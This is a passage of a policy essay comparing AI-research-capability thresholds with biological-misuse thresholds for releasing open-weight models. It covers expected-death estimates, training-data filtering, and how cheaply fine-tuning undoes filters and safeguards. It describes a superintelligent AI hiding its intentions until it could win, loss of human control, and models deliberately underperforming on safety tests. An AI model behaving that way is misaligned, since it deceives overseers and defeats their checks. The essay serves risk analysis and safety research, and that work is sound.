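The second half of premise 5 is that the harm from spreading research ability exceeds the harm that misuse thresholds guard against. If so, the AI-research threshold might deserve priority even though models probably cross the biological threshold first.

### Three meanings of "outrank"

The claim that AI research ability should outrank misuse could mean that it could cause more harm, that it leads to every other dangerous ability, or that a release rule needs only the AI-research threshold. Using only that threshold would be convenient because developers could stop testing for biology and hacking abilities, but it could be unsafe even if the first two claims are true.

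A rule based only on AI research ability would let a developer publish a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen but is poor at AI research. That model is already dangerous, even though AI research might do a thousand times more harm and a research model could eventually produce a better biology model. Release rules therefore need a misuse threshold as well.

Protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, are close to this case. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers typically publish the weights of specialised biological models, and that misuse of protein models could help people design new pathogens. These models can't write a training script, so they would never cross an AI-research threshold.

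| Model | Research threshold alone | Biological threshold alone | Withhold if it crosses either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps make a pathogen, poor at AI research | Published | Withheld | Withheld |
| Strong at AI research, knows little virology | Withheld | Published | Withheld |
| Strong at both | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

A developer who withholds any model that crosses either threshold does not need to rank them. Ranking matters when testers have limited time, when campaigners have limited influence, or when a model's benefits might justify accepting one risk but not the other.

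### The case for putting research ability first

A misuse threshold covers one kind of harm, but somebody could use a released model that can do AI research to build a stronger one with all the misuse abilities at once, including some that nobody has thought to test for. The builder might add no safeguards. People could also lose control of the stronger model. They might never regain control from AI systems more capable than themselves, whereas the survivors of a pandemic or a cyberattack can rebuild.

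In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander adds that he expects misuse to start small, which would give governments warning. The median death toll of the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism is zero, and he predicts that AI will make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. He thinks two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax letter would be enough for governments to act. A superintelligent AI, by contrast, would hide its intentions until it was confident of winning, so people have to prepare for it in advance. He would therefore save political effort for the risk of AI takeover.

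Waiting until a first attack to ban a technology works less well for open weights than for most technologies, because the ban would stop new releases without removing the copies people already have. Alexander also acknowledges that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. He is neutral about open models, partly because he thinks they add little to the risk of takeover, and he does not conclude that governments should restrict them.

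### The case for putting misuse first

Misusing a model takes little computing power, and the model's help can lead directly to harm. The victims, such as the patients in an outbreak or the customers of a hacked company, are identifiable. Police can investigate, courts can assign responsibility, and the public can see whether a rule is working.

Harm from research ability takes several more steps than harm from misuse, because somebody has to build a stronger model first. The few actors with enough chips to do so are also the most likely to have other ways to get the same help. Each step makes the harm less likely and gives governments another chance to intervene.

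But a risk that requires many steps can still be serious if the harm at the end is large enough, so the argument depends on how likely all the steps are to occur and how large the harm would be.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Soon after Anthropic took its precautions over Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimated the death toll from publishing the weights of models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, he put it at about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if only well-guarded closed models had this ability.

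This is an average over many possible years, most of which would have few deaths or none. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and Greenblatt thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33%, or some chance of much deadlier pandemics. Greenblatt calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many fairly competent bioterrorists there are. One commenter on the post thought 0.1% was too low.

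If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, these deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of openness are that large. To match the cost, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same model as a hosted service.

Greenblatt still thinks that releasing such models probably does more good than harm, because he is much more worried about AI takeover. He puts the chance of takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity, or about 1.6 billion people. Reducing that toll by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives, enough to offset a year of deaths from bioweapons. He thinks open models reduce the risk of takeover by helping safety researchers outside the AI companies and by making the public more aware of what AI can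 do.

Greenblatt says open models could increase the risk of takeover by helping outsiders make AI more capable. Because the risk is so large, even a small increase would also matter more than the bioweapons. His conclusion therefore depends on whether release reduces the risk more than it increases it, which he does not try to prove in the post. He describes release as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and does not campaign for it.

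Greenblatt thinks open release will probably become bad overall once models can significantly accelerate AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He therefore ranks research ability above help to amateurs with biology in terms of the size of the harm, but he does not think a research threshold alone would be enough. He thinks open release would probably also be bad once models could speed up the development of new bioweapons, and that it would be unacceptable for companies not to test whether models help amateurs or not to try to reduce that help.

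Models may be close to reaching his level of 1.5. METR's figures for Anthropic imply about 1.7 from AI alone. However, that figure was for scores on an index, not algorithms, and most downloaders would gain less. Greenblatt also guessed that large companies would probably not want to publish models this capable. That is less reassuring now that Z.ai has published GLM-5.2, which had probably reached OpenAI's High level in biology.

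### Comparing the toll with extinction

With 8 billion people alive, an added yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 80,000 amounts to 100,000 expected deaths a year. The risk would be about this large if extinction through an open release required four independent steps, each with a 1 in 17 chance that year. The number of steps is therefore not enough to show that misuse is the greater danger.

The comparison leaves out several things. Extinction would also prevent all future lives, so anyone who counts those lives would consider even a much smaller risk of it worse than the bioweapons. People could permanently lose control of AI without all dying, and a pandemic would also injure people and damage economies. Withholding a model may only delay either harm until somebody publishes a similar model.

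The two numbers also rest on very different evidence, because there are records of past pandemics and bioterrorist attacks but none of AI takeovers. Someone could put the extinction risk from releasing a research model at 1 in 8,000 or 1 in 800,000, and no existing data would show which was closer. In expected deaths, the first estimate would make research ability about ten times as harmful as help to amateurs with biology, and the second about a tenth as harmful. These estimates can justify taking research ability seriously, but they are too uncertain to justify neglecting biology.

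### Open models and safety research

Greenblatt's argument holds only if open models substantially help safety research. With the weights, researchers can study a model's internal calculations, train it however they like and work with a version that refuses nothing. Few companies let outsiders do all of this with their closed models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier.

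A commenter on Greenblatt's post disputed how much this matters. He had found little sign of safety researchers using the full R1, and said they mostly used smaller models, with 8 billion or 32 billion parameters. Greenblatt replied that researchers also used models with 70 billion parameters and would probably move to larger ones, but he thought there was a substantial chance that further open releases would hardly matter.

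If the commenter is right, an AI-research threshold would do little harm to safety research, because it would apply only to the most capable models and researchers could keep using the small ones. Work on removing dangerous knowledge from models partly supports him. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used the internals of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, to identify medical text, and trained its own models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. But some dangers, such as a model deliberately underperforming on safety tests, may be hard to study in models too weak to do this well. Companies could also reduce the harm by giving outside safety researchers deeper access to closed models. Greenblatt says this would make open models much less valuable for safety research.

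### What developers can leave out of a model

A developer whose model would be too good at biology to release safely may still be able to publish a version that is useful for other things by filtering hazardous material out of the training data.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data can work with little damage to the rest of the model. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes a filter for dangerous biology that removed about 10% of the training data, with minimal effect on unrelated knowledge. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that filtering had cut a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing, with no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose.

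Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve everything else. Their largest filtered model was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computing power by a factor of only about 30. The token filter slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology but had no noticeable effect on its knowledge of other sciences or the humanities.

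People who download the weights can restore the filtered knowledge by fine-tuning. Undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter took up to 305 million tokens of training text. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that this would cost less than $100 in chip time for someone who already had the text and the skill. In their own experiments, they removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models and then restored the lost performance. Restoring it took at most 20 hours on one H100 chip, or about $80, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might protect much larger models better.

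In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the knowledge harder to restore. Every 50 training steps, they updated the model once to make it worse at predicting medical documents. In a model with about a billion parameters, restoring the knowledge then took 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is about 20 times as many, but still only about 0.01% of the text the model was trained on.

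Defences that developers add after the main training are weaker still. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, people can undo current ones in minutes with a few dozen training examples. A model can also use dangerous information it never learned. Casper and colleagues describe a model with no knowledge of biological threats that could answer questions about them when researchers gave it a relevant textbook or paper.

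Filtering probably works best against novices, who may not know how to fine-tune a model or where to find the data. Greenblatt guesses that filtering, or making a model robustly forget what it has learned, might cut the biological risk of an open release by a factor of two or three.

A model that is good at AI research could weaken this protection by doing the fine-tuning for the novice. Restoring virology knowledge to a small filtered model is much like the tasks agents already do on PostTrainBench, provided the agent doesn't refuse and the data is available. Unlike building a frontier model, it takes hardly any computing power. This is the best concrete reason to think that research ability leads to other dangerous abilities. It doesn't make the biological threshold redundant, because a model that already knows virology doesn't need this fine-tuning.

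### Why research ability is harder to remove

AI research uses programming, mathematics, statistics and general reasoning, which are also what most customers want from a model. Developers can remove programming ability, but the resulting model would be no use for writing software. *Reveal and Release* (2025) had a model write answers to programming problems and then trained it to forget how. On a demanding version of the test, the share of problems it solved at the first attempt fell to zero, though it could still do the mathematics problems.

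A developer would need a model that writes good software but can't improve AI models, and none of the filtering studies tried to produce one. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate a harmful ability from a closely related useful one, such as attacking computer systems from defending them. AI research and ordinary programming are probably at least as hard to separate, since a training script is an ordinary program.

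Leaving only machine learning papers and textbooks out of the training data would preserve more of the model's usefulness, but the model could look up what it had missed. GLM-5.2's gain from TrainExplorer's library of findings shows how well looking things up can work, even for a model that has already learned a lot about AI. Governments could restrict access to data on dangerous viruses, as Maiwald and colleagues suggest, but the machine learning literature is already public. The companies and states most able to use a research model could also retrain it most easily.

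For now, the only reliable way to enforce an AI-research threshold on open release is to withhold the whole model. The public would then lose the most capable open models for programming, whereas under a biological threshold it may lose only some virology knowledge. As models get better at programming and reasoning, more of them would also cross a fixed threshold, until it amounted to a ban on publishing any leading model.

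### What withholding costs

The cost is lower if the developer still offers the model as a hosted service, because the public then loses only the advantages of having the weights. Suppose these were worth 0.05% of the world's output, or roughly $50 billion a year. At Greenblatt's values for a life, withholding the weights would have to save between 5,000 and 50,000 lives a year to be worthwhile. Reducing the yearly risk of extinction by between 1 in 1.6 million and 1 in 160,000 would prevent that many deaths in expectation. The 0.05% is only an illustration, and the calculation leaves out any benefit to safety research, but on these numbers a research threshold could be worth its economic cost even if it reduced the risk only slightly. If a rival soon published a similar model, though, the threshold might not reduce the risk at all.

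Advocates of openness think the advantages of open weights are large. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the July open letter, which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. The signatories argue that open weights let small firms, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without paying frontier prices for every task, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and stop the benefits of AI from going only to a few companies. They compare open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet.

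The signatories also consider openness a form of safety. Closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and if everybody relies on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure. Defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and Hugging Face's reliance on GLM-5.2 after the July attack supports this. An AI-research threshold could have kept GLM-5.2 from defenders, since it was among the best open models on PostTrainBench. Companies could give vetted defenders special access to closed models, but a small firm under attack may not have time to apply.

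Some advocates care most about freedom. The Cato Institute argues that open models make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information. Alexander doubts that open weights can last, but he thinks they could determine whether people enter an age of advanced AI as independent owners or as "corporate serfs".

The letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but its signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is workable for hacking, where an early attack can show what a model does. It is much less workable for research ability, because the harm would come from a later model that nobody has built yet.

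The signatories also want governments to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, and list "self-improving models" among the things open weights could let organisations own. More computing power would let more downloaders use a released model's research ability to build stronger models. The signatories want this because it would spread the ability to build advanced AI beyond a few companies, but an AI-research threshold would be meant to prevent much of that spread.
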